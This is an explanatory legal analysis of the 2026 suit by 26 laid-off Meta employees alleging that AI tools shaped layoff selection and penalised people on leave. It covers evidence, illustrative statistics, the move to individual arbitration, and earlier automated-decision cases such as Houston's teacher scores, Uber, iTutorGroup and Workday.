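The drafts could be almost enough to settle some cases. The manager whom Meta laid off 16 days into a medical leave must have started that leave in early May. Doan says leaders had confirmed some decisions by 22 April. If the manager was already on the list then, his absence cannot be the reason, although an earlier request for leave could be. If Meta first added him in the second week of May, it would have to explain what had changed.

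Anyone checking the spreadsheets would need their editing history, because a final version might omit a column that leaders had used earlier. Logs would not show whether a director had glanced at a colleague's screen or asked a manager in person who was "AI Native." But if a search of Metamate's logs found no questions about whom to cut, that would support Meta's denial far better than Doan's word alone.

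The rating inputs matter most for the claim that leave lowered people's scores, because they bear on what Doan left unanswered. They would include the text of each review, the manager's notes, any figures from Checkpoint and the changes managers made in calibration. If a plaintiff's rating fell after a leave, an arbitrator could compare these records from before and after the leave.

### Looking for a pattern among 10,000 employees

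Statistics could show whether people who had taken leave lost their jobs unusually often, even if nobody wrote down a reason. In an invented example, a unit has 10,000 employees, 1,000 of whom took leave, and the company cuts 1,000 jobs. If leave made no difference, about 100 of the people cut would be leave-takers, but in this example 160 are.

| Group | Employees | Lost their jobs | Share cut | Share kept |
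|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 84% |
| Took no leave | 9,000 | 840 | 9.3% | 90.7% |

A random draw would rarely produce exactly 100 leave-takers. The standard deviation measures how much the number usually varies by chance, and here it is the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (9,000 ÷ 9,999), or about 9. The 1,000 is the number of cuts, 0.1 and 0.9 are the shares of staff who did and did not take leave, and the last term adjusts for the fact that each person can be cut only once.

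By chance alone, the number would fall between 82 and 118 about 95 percent of the time. The actual excess of 60 is about 6.7 standard deviations, and a random draw would produce an excess that large less than once in a billion tries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation.

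The same figures pass another common test, the four-fifths rule. Under it, federal agencies generally suspect disparate impact when one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the best-treated group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to repeal. It covers groups defined by characteristics such as sex and race, so it would not formally apply to leave-takers, but employers often use such ratios as a quick check.

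In a layoff, the people an employer "selects" can be the ones it keeps. The unit kept 84 percent of leave-takers and 90.7 percent of everyone else, a ratio of 0.93, which is above the test's threshold of 0.8. Yet leave-takers were 1.7 times as likely as other staff to lose their jobs. The disparity looks small in the retention ratio because the company kept most people in both groups. To fail the test, it would have had to cut at least 266 leave-takers, a rate more than three times that for other staff.

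In very small groups the rule makes the opposite error and can flag a difference that arose by chance. If a team of ten includes two leave-takers and loses one person at random, that person has a one-in-five chance of being a leave-taker. If so, the team keeps half its leave-takers and all its other members, and the resulting ratio of 0.5 fails the rule badly but is hardly evidence of bias.

### Innocent and hidden explanations

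A gap of 6.7 standard deviations rules out chance, but it does not prove that anyone lost a job because they took leave. Suppose the unit has two divisions. One employs 2,000 people, including 440 leave-takers, and cuts 30 percent of its staff. The other employs 8,000, including 560 leave-takers, and cuts 5 percent. If each division cuts leave-takers at the same rate as everyone else, 132 lose their jobs in the first and 28 in the second, which again makes 160. The gap arises because leave-takers were overrepresented in the division with the deeper cuts.

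This could matter at Meta, which cut about a tenth of its staff overall but nearly 40 percent of Doe 26's team. An analyst should therefore compare leave-takers with colleagues in the same decisional unit and add up the differences across units.

Adjusting for performance is riskier. Suppose instead that the company gives 2,000 of the 10,000 employees a low rating and cuts half of them at random. The low-rated group includes 320 leave-takers and 1,680 others, so the company cuts 160 leave-takers and 840 others. Among low-rated employees, leave made no difference to who was cut. But 32 percent of leave-takers had a low rating, compared with about 19 percent of everyone else.

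Meta could point to the equal treatment of low-rated staff and say, correctly in that case, that its leaders behaved neutrally. The plaintiffs would ask why so many leave-takers had low ratings. If about 19 percent of the same people had low ratings before they went on leave, something about the leave or the return probably caused the additional low ratings. If the figure was already 32 percent, the leave did not cause the difference. Meta makes a version of this argument about Doe 15.

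Even if a pattern were proven, each worker would still need evidence about their own rating and selection. If Meta had laid off leave-takers at the same 9.3 percent rate as other staff, about 93 of them would still have lost their jobs. The other 67, or 42 percent of the 160 leave-takers laid off, cannot be identified from the statistics.

### Why 26 plaintiffs cannot show the pattern

In the passage HRD quotes, the complaint states that leave-takers "were disproportionately selected for layoff." To prove that, the plaintiffs need to know how many leave-takers Meta cut and how many it kept, and the same two numbers for other employees. Their own cases provide 26 examples of leave-takers Meta cut, but no information about the other three numbers.

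The 26 plaintiffs are also not a random sample of the people Meta laid off, because leave or an accommodation brought them together. In the invented unit, a fair lottery would cut about 100 leave-takers, almost enough for four such groups. If there were 2,600 plaintiffs, their number would be much harder to explain by chance, but an analyst would still have to know how many of Meta's staff had taken leave.

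Meta could run the comparison itself because it knows who took leave, even if leaders could not see that information when they chose whom to lay off. Large employers often check planned layoffs for gaps by sex, race and age, usually through lawyers, so workers may have trouble obtaining the results. Testing the final list would be more useful here than testing the AI systems for bias, because it could reveal a gap whether software or a manager caused it.

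### Why layoff packages disclose ages but not leave

Federal law gives laid-off workers some of these numbers for age before they decide whether to sue. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 applies when an employer offers severance in a group layoff and asks workers aged 40 or over to give up age discrimination claims in return. The employer must give them at least 45 days to consider the offer. It must also list the job titles and ages of the people it selected, and the ages of the people in the same job classification or unit it did not select. Without that information, the waiver of age claims is invalid.

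The regulations under this act use the term "decisional unit" for the part of a company from which the employer chose, which may be why the term appears in Doan's declaration.

Franchet's suit shows how workers can use the lists. SightsIn Plus reported that, based on data Meta gave to terminated staff, he alleges it laid off employees aged 40 and older at 1.5 times the rate of younger colleagues, and those aged 50 and older at 2.5 times. Meta could still answer that older employees were concentrated in teams it cut heavily, but Franchet had these figures before discovery.

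The FMLA, the ADA and Title VII do not require a similar list before a worker gives up claims under those laws. Congress wrote the 1990 rule for age waivers because someone leaving in a group layoff can seldom tell from their own case whether the employer favoured younger people. The same reasoning applies to leave, but a list of leave-takers would create a privacy problem. In a small team, colleagues could identify who had been ill from an entry showing that a 43-year-old designer had taken medical leave. The ADA also requires employers to keep confidential the medical information they obtain about their staff.

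Totals would reveal much less. An employer could report that 60 people in a large unit had taken leave in the past two years and that it had selected 11 of them for layoff, without giving job titles or reasons for leave. Under the present rule, a Meta worker with an age list can work out the size of the decisional unit and the number of cuts. In a small team, the worker might also remember who had taken leave, but in a unit of several hundred people they would need Meta's leave records.

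## The August 2026 hearing and the move to private arbitration

By the hearing on 24 August, Orrick had Meta's explanation for choosing the four visa holders and a full round of written argument, neither of which he had in July. According to Miller, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a preliminary injunction and that the record did not persuade him they were likely to succeed. He thought arbitration was probably the better place for their claims and said they could pursue their request for an independent audit there.

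Orrick was indicating how he expected to rule, as judges often do at a hearing before issuing a written order. The hearing is the last known step in the court case. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether he has issued a written ruling or treated the visa holders separately. There is also no known coverage of an appeal, related suit, agency charge, settlement or new plaintiff. There could still have been a charge or settlement, because the EEOC keeps workers' charges confidential and most settlements are private. Any order after 20 September would have come too late for visa holders whose jobs ended on 22 July.

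Without the injunction, the plaintiffs could still pursue their arbitrations and ask an arbitrator for similar protection. The American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2026) allow an arbitrator to grant an injunction while a case is pending, but appointing an arbitrator takes weeks. The association can appoint an emergency arbitrator within one business day, but only if the arbitration agreement provides for emergency relief or both sides consent to it after the dispute begins.

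### Why each worker has to proceed alone

The plaintiffs could file one joint lawsuit for temporary relief, but their agreements require them to arbitrate separately. Employers can require this under *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis*, a 5–4 Supreme Court decision from 2018. Jacob Lewis, a technical writer at the software company Epic Systems, wanted to sue over unpaid overtime for himself and his colleagues, but his agreement with the company required individual arbitration.

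Lewis relied on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection." He argued that this protection covered suing as a group. Epic relied on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as they enforce other contracts. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, concluded that the 1935 law protects organising and collective bargaining but does not give workers a right to class or group lawsuits. Courts therefore had to enforce the agreements, including the ban on group claims.

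Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called the *Epic* decision "egregiously wrong" in her dissent. She argued that few workers would pursue a small claim alone if it could cost them more than they stood to win. Her argument applies less well to Meta's engineers, whose lost pay and stock could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But all 26 need evidence about the same layoff, and after *Epic*, Meta can require each of them to seek it separately.

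Congress created one exception in 2022 that lets workers take sexual harassment disputes to court despite an arbitration agreement. A former Meta employee tried to use it for retaliation claims, but a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the suit did not adequately allege sexual harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025). Claims about pregnancy or medical leave would normally not qualify either, because they don't allege sexual harassment.

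Meta does not always succeed in moving a case to arbitration. In January 2026, a California state judge refused to send a former engineer's suit alleging bias against white men to arbitration (Kim, 2026, *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers*). The layoff plaintiffs, however, have not tried to get out of their arbitration agreements, and they accept that an arbitrator must decide whether Meta discriminated against them.

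### From the demand to the award

Under the association's standard rules, a worker begins by filing a written demand with a copy of the agreement and paying a fee. Meta then has 14 days to respond. The association sends both sides the same list of arbitrators with employment experience, and each side has 14 days to strike out names and rank the rest. One arbitrator hears the case unless the agreement provides for more. Meta's agreements may change some of these rules.

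The hearing takes place by video unless the parties agree or the arbitrator decides otherwise. Witnesses answer questions from both sides, but the arbitrator does not have to follow the formal rules of evidence. Once the hearing closes, the arbitrator normally has 30 days to issue an award, which is a written decision with reasons. The award can include any remedy a court could have granted, such as back pay, reinstatement or lawyers' fees.

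The lawsuit may have slowed the arbitrations. The association suspends work on a case for 90 days if either side seeks a court's intervention within 30 days of the association taking up the case, and shows that it has done so. If the association suspended the cases in July, they would have been on hold until about October.

The arbitrator also controls discovery and can order Meta to hand over documents, answer written questions and make witnesses available for questioning under oath before the hearing. The documents must be relevant and material to the outcome, and the arbitrator has to keep the process efficient and economical. If Meta deliberately disobeyed an order, the arbitrator could assume that the missing evidence would have hurt Meta's case.

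In private arbitration, an engineer who asks for her own ratings and the spreadsheet her director used would probably get them. To show that Meta cut leave-takers unusually often, she would also need leave records and ratings on the scale of 10,000 colleagues, and Meta can object that this is too much for a dispute about one job. The same request would look more proportionate in a class action because the outcome would apply to thousands of people.

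A manager who helped draw up the layoff list and has since left Meta is not a party to the arbitration. An arbitrator can summon that person to a hearing and tell them to bring documents, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2017 that the Federal Arbitration Act does not let arbitrators order outsiders to produce documents beforehand. The worker's lawyer might therefore not see important emails until the hearing.

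### Who could order the audit

The rules do not mention an audit of an employer's selection process, but they are broad enough to allow one. An arbitrator can require any exchange of information they consider necessary, and the parties must produce any evidence the arbitrator needs to decide the case. Because Meta denies that it had any selection scores to recalculate, an arbitrator would probably want to see the selection records before appointing an auditor.

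A worker who hires her own statistician normally pays for the analysis, although she may recover the expense if she wins. But the American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2024) requires the company to pay for evidence produced at the arbitrator's direction. If that schedule applies and an arbitrator orders the analysis, Meta could have to pay for it.

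Each arbitrator would make this decision separately. One might order a full audit for Doe 4 while another refuses one for Doe 26, even though both are level 5 scientists whom Meta says it selected by the same two criteria. An auditor who had rebuilt the scoring for one plaintiff could check the other 25 with little extra work. Meta could agree to a single audit for all of them, but it has little reason to do so.

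### What stays private

Carlton Fields expects individual, confidential hearings to decide the merits. The association's own duty of confidentiality binds only the association and the arbitrator, not the worker or Meta. A worker could in principle tell former colleagues what she had learned, unless her agreement or an order from the arbitrator forbids it. Either side can ask for such an order, and Meta would have reason to if the evidence included its internal software or other employees' ratings.

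Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers but is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even after proving that a system discriminates, "you have no way of sharing that information with other employees." The limit may be less complete for these 26 people than she suggests, because they share the same lawyers, who would know after the first case which records exist and which questions produced useful answers. A confidentiality order could still stop the lawyers from using the documents again. Other laid-off employees with different lawyers would have to start without that knowledge or those documents.

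Arbitrators would also be free to reach opposite results on much the same evidence, with one finding that Meta had counted leave against a designer and another finding that it had not done so against an engineer. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer, told Black that he expects the cases to end in confidential agreements with little value as precedent, even if the workers do well.

Some information may still become public. The association may publish an award after removing the names of the parties and witnesses. California also requires arbitration providers to disclose basic data about their cases, including the company's name, who won and the amount awarded. An outsider could eventually learn from that data that Meta had lost a case, but not what the arbitrator thought of its software.

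The request for an injunction put Meta's defense on the public record, whereas in arbitration alone Meta might have given the same account only in private. Doan's two sworn declarations describe the criteria, the dates and the reasons for choosing four people. The plaintiffs' lawyers can now compare her declarations with the documents in every case and ask her about any differences.

### Mistakes a court cannot correct

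The losing side has almost no right of appeal. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for corruption or fraud, for evident bias, for serious misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrator exceeded their powers. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not enough. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties cannot widen these grounds by contract.

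The Ninth Circuit's test is whether leave was a negative factor in the dismissal. A trial judge who instead required a worker to prove that leave was the only reason would risk reversal, but an arbitrator's award based on the same mistake would probably stand. Meta runs the same risk, since it would have to accept an award that wrongly treated its criteria as unlawful.

Another dispute involving Meta is testing these limits. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta opened an arbitration against her on 7 March that year and won an interim award five days later. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026) seeks to overturn the award under the arbitration act and the First Amendment. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that the award bars her from promoting the book or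 disparaging Meta. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. Her agreement and claims differ from those of the layoff plaintiffs, but the case shows how quickly an arbitrator can act when a procedure for urgent relief is available.

### Speed, cost and who wins

Some evidence supports employers' claim that arbitration is faster than going to court. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), Alexander Colvin, a labour relations scholar at Cornell, examined 3,945 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association had closed between 2003 and 2007. The 1,213 that ended in an award after a hearing took about a year on average, much less time than a case usually takes to reach trial. Employers paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing fee in 97 percent of those cases.

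Workers won 21.4 percent of the decided cases, with a median award of $36,500. Both figures were lower than those found in studies of court trials. Workers also did worse against employers that appeared in several arbitrations. Colvin noted that large employers might do better because of their experience and resources, so this result does not prove that arbitrators favoured them.

The comparison with court is also imperfect because judges dismiss many discrimination claims before trial, which leaves stronger cases for juries. Under the association's current rules, an arbitrator may consider a request to end a case early only if the request is likely to succeed and to resolve or narrow the issues. More weak claims may therefore reach a hearing in arbitration and lose there. The award figures are a poor guide to what Meta's staff might win, because more than 80 percent of the workers in Colvin's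 study earned less than $100,000 a year.

Markovitz still thinks the odds are "heavily stacked" against the Meta plaintiffs because their claims are going to arbitration. Losing a public trial and pooled evidence would most hurt plaintiffs who have to prove that there was a hidden scoring system. It would matter less to those who have a written review or a manager's remark, because an arbitrator could weigh that evidence as easily as a jury could.

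### What many claims at once can change

Workers who cannot sue as a class sometimes file hundreds or thousands of individual arbitration claims together, which puts pressure on the company because it has to pay fees for each one. In ordinary cases, the employee pays a capped filing fee and the employer pays the remaining fees and the arbitrator, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Employment Arbitration Rules, Forms & Fee Schedule*. California also bars employers from making employees pay more in fees than they would in court, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*.

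The association can apply its mass-arbitration fees once workers with the same or coordinated lawyers file 25 similar demands. The Meta group has 26 members, just enough to reach that threshold if everyone filed. The association decides whether to use that fee schedule, and there is no public sign of whether it has. Under the 2024 rates, the administrative fees would be as follows if all 26 cases reached a hearing.

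| Fee | 26 workers together | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Case fees | $3,250 | $8,450 |
| Selecting arbitrators | $3,900 | $28,600 |
| Hearings | $0 | $19,500 |
| Total | $7,150 | $56,550 |

Each worker would pay $275. Meta would also pay the arbitrators, which would cost far more. If each arbitrator charged $600 an hour and spent 60 hours on a case (invented but plausible figures), their bills would total $936,000, a small sum for Meta. On the same assumptions, a group of 2,000 workers would cost Meta about $76 million, roughly what it plans to spend on capital projects in five or six hours.

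Groups of that size exist. One lawyer, Shannon Liss-Riordan, represents more than 2,000 former Twitter workers seeking arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Corp. Resists Twitter Layoff Battles as Risks Spread*. She said she had also been filing a court case against the company every week. The Meta group could grow, but many laid-off workers had a reason to stay out because accepting severance usually means giving up legal claims.

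*Arbitration Agreement Enforceability and Mass Arbitration* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, calls the tactic an abuse. It quotes the Ninth Circuit's remark in *Jones v. Starz Entertainment* (2025) that the claims before it seemed "geared more toward racking up procedural costs" than proving the allegations. In that case, the arbitration provider had combined thousands of similar consumer claims, and the court refused to order separate proceedings. This criticism fits the 26 Meta plaintiffs less well because their claims are large and depend on different facts.

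Companies that wrote the arbitration agreements sometimes object when many people use them. In February 2026 Meta tried to move newly filed arbitration demands over social media addiction into court. The judge said she had no jurisdiction over the demands. She also remarked that big companies insist on arbitration and then "complain about it" (Atkins, 2026, *'The Shoe Is On The Other Foot'*).

Workers who file together must each still prove their own case, and a win for one does not entitle the others to money. But filing together gives their lawyers up to 26 chances to obtain the selection records and question Meta's witnesses. It can also make a group settlement easier, because the association's starting fee for mass cases covers appointing a mediator for the whole group. Meta could then settle all 26 cases without any arbitrator deciding whether it had used AI to choose the workers for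 layoffs.

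## Earlier cases about automated decisions on workers, and what this case adds

Several groups of workers went to court over automated decisions before the Meta plaintiffs did, and most had some evidence from the start that software had played a part. The Meta plaintiffs know that Meta measured their work, but they have no comparable evidence that the measurements reached the people who chose whom to lay off.

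### The Houston teachers' secret scores

In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district began rating teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the model compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five ratings. Scores below −2 earned the lowest rating. A teacher whose students fell 3 points short of average growth, with a standard error of 1.4, would score about −2.1 and receive that rating.

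From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district added low scores to its official reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, pushing out between 20 and 25 percent of them in each of the next few years.

When the teachers' union and several of its members sued in 2014, they already knew the district used the scores, because its written policy listed them and some termination letters cited them. But they could not check whether a score was correct. SAS treated the calculation as a trade secret and did not share it even with the district, which never verified the results. The plaintiffs' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either. The district would not correct an individual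 teacher's score, because that would have meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could have changed everyone else's.

The teachers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law. A public school teacher's contract can count as property. In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go forward because the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He rejected their other claims, including one that the model was too inaccurate to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools."

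The district had argued, much as Meta does, that people made the final decisions. It said the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The district's written policies and targets supported his conclusion, but no comparable document from Meta is public.

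The two sides settled that October, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the AFT, the national teachers' union. Meta's employees cannot bring the same claim, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts governments, not private companies.

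### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers in three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers relied on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people ask what data a company holds about them and restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

In one of the cases, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software used dozens of rules to flag possible fraud and that two employees then made the final decision, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court accepted that a person had been involved in one driver's case, because Uber had interviewed him. In the other three, Uber had not explained what its employees contributed, and the court found that the decisions were fully automated and the human reviews were not "much more than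 a purely symbolic act," as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers.

The drivers had learned about the software partly from Uber's privacy notice, which said the company used automated decisions to deactivate accounts for fraud. They had also asked Uber for their data and for an explanation of how it made such decisions. The court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified refusing any explanation. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to grant drivers' requests for access to data including their "fraud probability score" and earnings profile, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

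The Uber drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A separate complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, without any human involvement. Uber plans to appeal. It says people reviewed every permanent deactivation and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's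 *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

Drivers have also used their right of access to look for patterns across many workers. The foundation WIE International has brought a collective action over how Uber's software sets pay and assigns rides, which it describes in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. Its economists analysed trip data that the foundation had obtained through access requests. They preliminarily estimated that 48 percent of the drivers in the Dutch data were earning less per hour than before, and that these drivers lost an average of €7,508 a year. The foundation had this analysis when it sued, whereas the Meta plaintiffs would have to seek data for a similar comparison through discovery.

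The Dutch court and Orrick also treated a lack of evidence differently. Uber lost in three drivers' cases because it gave too little detail about what its employees had done, while Orrick put the burden on the workers. Meta also gave individual reasons for selecting four of the workers, which is more than Uber offered for those drivers.

### iTutorGroup's age filter

iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued it in May 2022. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. This was a claim of disparate treatment under the federal age discrimination law. An explicit age limit is intentional, so the plaintiffs did not need statistics about a neutral rule.

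One applicant discovered the filter when she applied to iTutorGroup twice. The software rejected her immediately when she gave her real birth date. About a day later, she submitted an otherwise identical application with a more recent birth date, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview, HR Dive reported. A laid-off employee cannot make the same comparison, because she cannot go through the same layoff again without having taken leave. The audit that the Meta plaintiffs want is the closest substitute.

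iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000, as EEOC (2023) announced. Divided among more than 200 rejected applicants, that is less than $1,825 each. The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. The settlement still barred it from asking applicants for their birth dates before offering them a job.

The case tested very little about the software because the parties settled before turning to how it had rejected people. They had agreed to exchange evidence first on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.* The court-approved settlement runs until at least September 2028. A program that compares a birth date with a cutoff does not need AI, though lawyers often describe this as an AI case.

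### *Mobley v. Workday*

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to manage job applications. He alleges that the software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026). He says it discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

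Mobley did not see how the software worked. He inferred its role from the number and timing of his rejections. He says he once applied shortly before 1 a.m. and was rejected within an hour, when it seems unlikely that a recruiter was reading applications. Workday had also advertised software that could move candidates forward automatically, which made his inference more plausible but did not show that the software treated older applicants worse.

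In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let most of the disparate-impact claims continue, Dorrian reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. She ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency" because it did not recruit candidates, but that it could be an "agent" of the employers if they had given it their usual task of rejecting or advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

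On 16 May 2025 Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people have to opt into, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who does not opt out. The order covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom it had not recommended for employment. Workday speculated that this could mean hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread alleged discrimination did not excuse a company from notifying applicants.

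Her order was preliminary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm that advises employers, noted that plaintiffs need to show little at this stage. Employers typically ask the court to break up the collective after discovery, when the judge examines the evidence more strictly.

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, according to a release by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). At a hearing in June, the judge called it "odd" for Workday, a Californian company, to argue that California's civil rights laws did not apply (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Workday then failed to avoid the claims under California law (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

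Mobley can pursue his claims in open court because he never signed an arbitration agreement with Workday. He applied to other companies that used Workday's software, and Wiessner reported that Workday has no arbitration agreements with its customers' applicants. Meta's employees did sign arbitration agreements with Meta, which both employed them and ran the tools they blame.

The Meta plaintiffs could not easily avoid this problem by suing a supplier. Some of Meta's internal tools used models from Anthropic and Google, but selling a company a general-purpose model is different from making its staffing decisions. Under Lin's reasoning, a supplier would probably count as Meta's agent only if Meta had given it part of the job of choosing whom to lay off.

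### Nicolas Franchet's age claim against Meta

In March 2026, four months before the AI case, Franchet sued Meta over its 2025 layoffs. He had worked there for 13 years and was 54 when Meta dismissed him. He says he lost more than 16,000 unvested shares worth nearly $12 million, according to *Meta Hit With Lawsuit Alleging Older Employees Were Disproportionately Laid Off* (Harikrishnan, 2026).

His case is about managers' ratings, and published accounts of it do not mention AI. He disputes his "lowest performer" label by pointing to stock that Meta awarded him in 2023 under a programme for top performers. Meta had to give lists of ages to departing staff, which let him compare layoff rates without knowing how the ratings were calculated.

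He sued in a state court in San Francisco (Gizmodo's *Meta Unfairly Targeted Older Workers During Layoffs Last Year, Lawsuit Claims* (2026)). Meta declined to comment on the allegations or the statistics. No ruling on his claims is known, and it is unclear whether Meta could require him to arbitrate them. If the case stays in court, he may obtain testimony about how Meta's managers rated employees before a layoff. That testimony could help the 2026 plaintiffs, although it would concern an earlier review and a different layoff.

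### Whether the Meta suit is the first of its kind

A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) said the Meta case "appears to be the first" against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. Black was slightly more cautious, calling it one of the first about using AI to terminate employees. The Reuters description seems right, but only because it is so specific.

The table compares the Meta suit with the earlier cases and a British dispute. In that dispute, three make-up artists at a brand owned by Estée Lauder lost their jobs after software helped score their video interviews in a redundancy round. The company settled with them out of court.

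| Case | Group layoff? | Software allegedly helped to choose? | Large US company? | Filed in a US court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | No | Yes | No, a school district | Yes |
| Uber drivers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| iTutorGroup | No, hiring | Yes | No | Yes |
| Workday | No, hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estée Lauder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Franchet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Doe v. Meta* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

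An employee at another company may have made the same claim in a private arbitration that nobody reported. The Meta suit is public mainly because the plaintiffs asked a court for temporary relief.

Dismissal and hiring cases differ in the evidence available. Rejected applicants usually know little about the employer or the people it preferred. The Meta plaintiffs had managers, past ratings and colleagues an arbitrator could compare them with. But Meta also knew much more about them than an employer knows about an applicant, so it can offer a wider range of lawful reasons for dismissing them, such as a lack of specialised experience.

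The focus on leave is newer than the focus on dismissal. iTutorGroup's alleged filter needed each applicant's birth date, and the company could have fixed the problem by deleting the filter. Leave can hurt someone's score even if the software has no record of it. Leave claims also fall under the Ninth Circuit's "negative factor" test, which none of the other cases in the table involved.

Meta's alleged use of its own tools is less novel, since the EEOC said iTutorGroup had also programmed its own application software. But in-house tools make it harder for workers to find evidence outside the company. Workday sells its product to many employers, so it has to describe publicly what the product does, and applicants to different companies can compare their experiences. Meta had no reason to advertise Metamate or its dashboards to customers.

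### What the July order binds

Orrick's order of 17 July binds only Meta and the 26 plaintiffs. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other courts or other judges in the same district, so Lin and Orrick, who both sit in the Northern District of California, do not have to follow each other. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that such a decision does not even bind the same judge in a different case.

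The order also did not decide any of the plaintiffs' claims or find that Meta selected people lawfully. Under *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), a judge's findings on a preliminary injunction do not bind the court at a later trial. Orrick's comments at the August hearing carry even less weight.

An arbitrator's award would bind only Meta and the worker in that case. An employee of another company would gain no legal right from it, even if the American Arbitration Association published it.

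By contrast, trial courts in nine western states would have to follow a published Ninth Circuit opinion. But there is no known appeal, and even if there were one, the court might decide only whether the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm, leaving the questions about AI and leave unanswered.

None of the earlier cases fills this gap. Smith's Houston opinion and Lin's rulings come from trial courts, iTutorGroup settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the Amsterdam judgments apply European law. An arbitrator considering how leave affected a rating would find firmer guidance in *Liu v. Amway*, although that case did not involve software.

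### What other courts could borrow

Judges often adopt reasoning from rulings that do not bind them. In the Houston case, Smith discussed a Tennessee court's ruling on a similar teacher-rating model "only for its persuasive, not precedential, value." Another judge could use Orrick's order the same way.

Employers will probably quote his remark that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened." It applies well to other emergency requests, where workers need evidence within days. It should matter much less when an employer asks a judge to dismiss a case at the outset, because the judge must then assume that the workers' plausible factual allegations are true. Mobley was not present when employers rejected him either, yet Lin let his case continue. Workers who can sue in open court may therefore reach discovery with evidence too weak to win an emergency order.

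Orrick's view that losing immigration status is probably irreparable harm is useful to workers on employer-sponsored visas. The reasoning does not depend on AI, so they could use it to challenge almost any allegedly unlawful dismissal. It would help most when the worker also has strong evidence of why the employer chose them, which the four Meta plaintiffs lacked.

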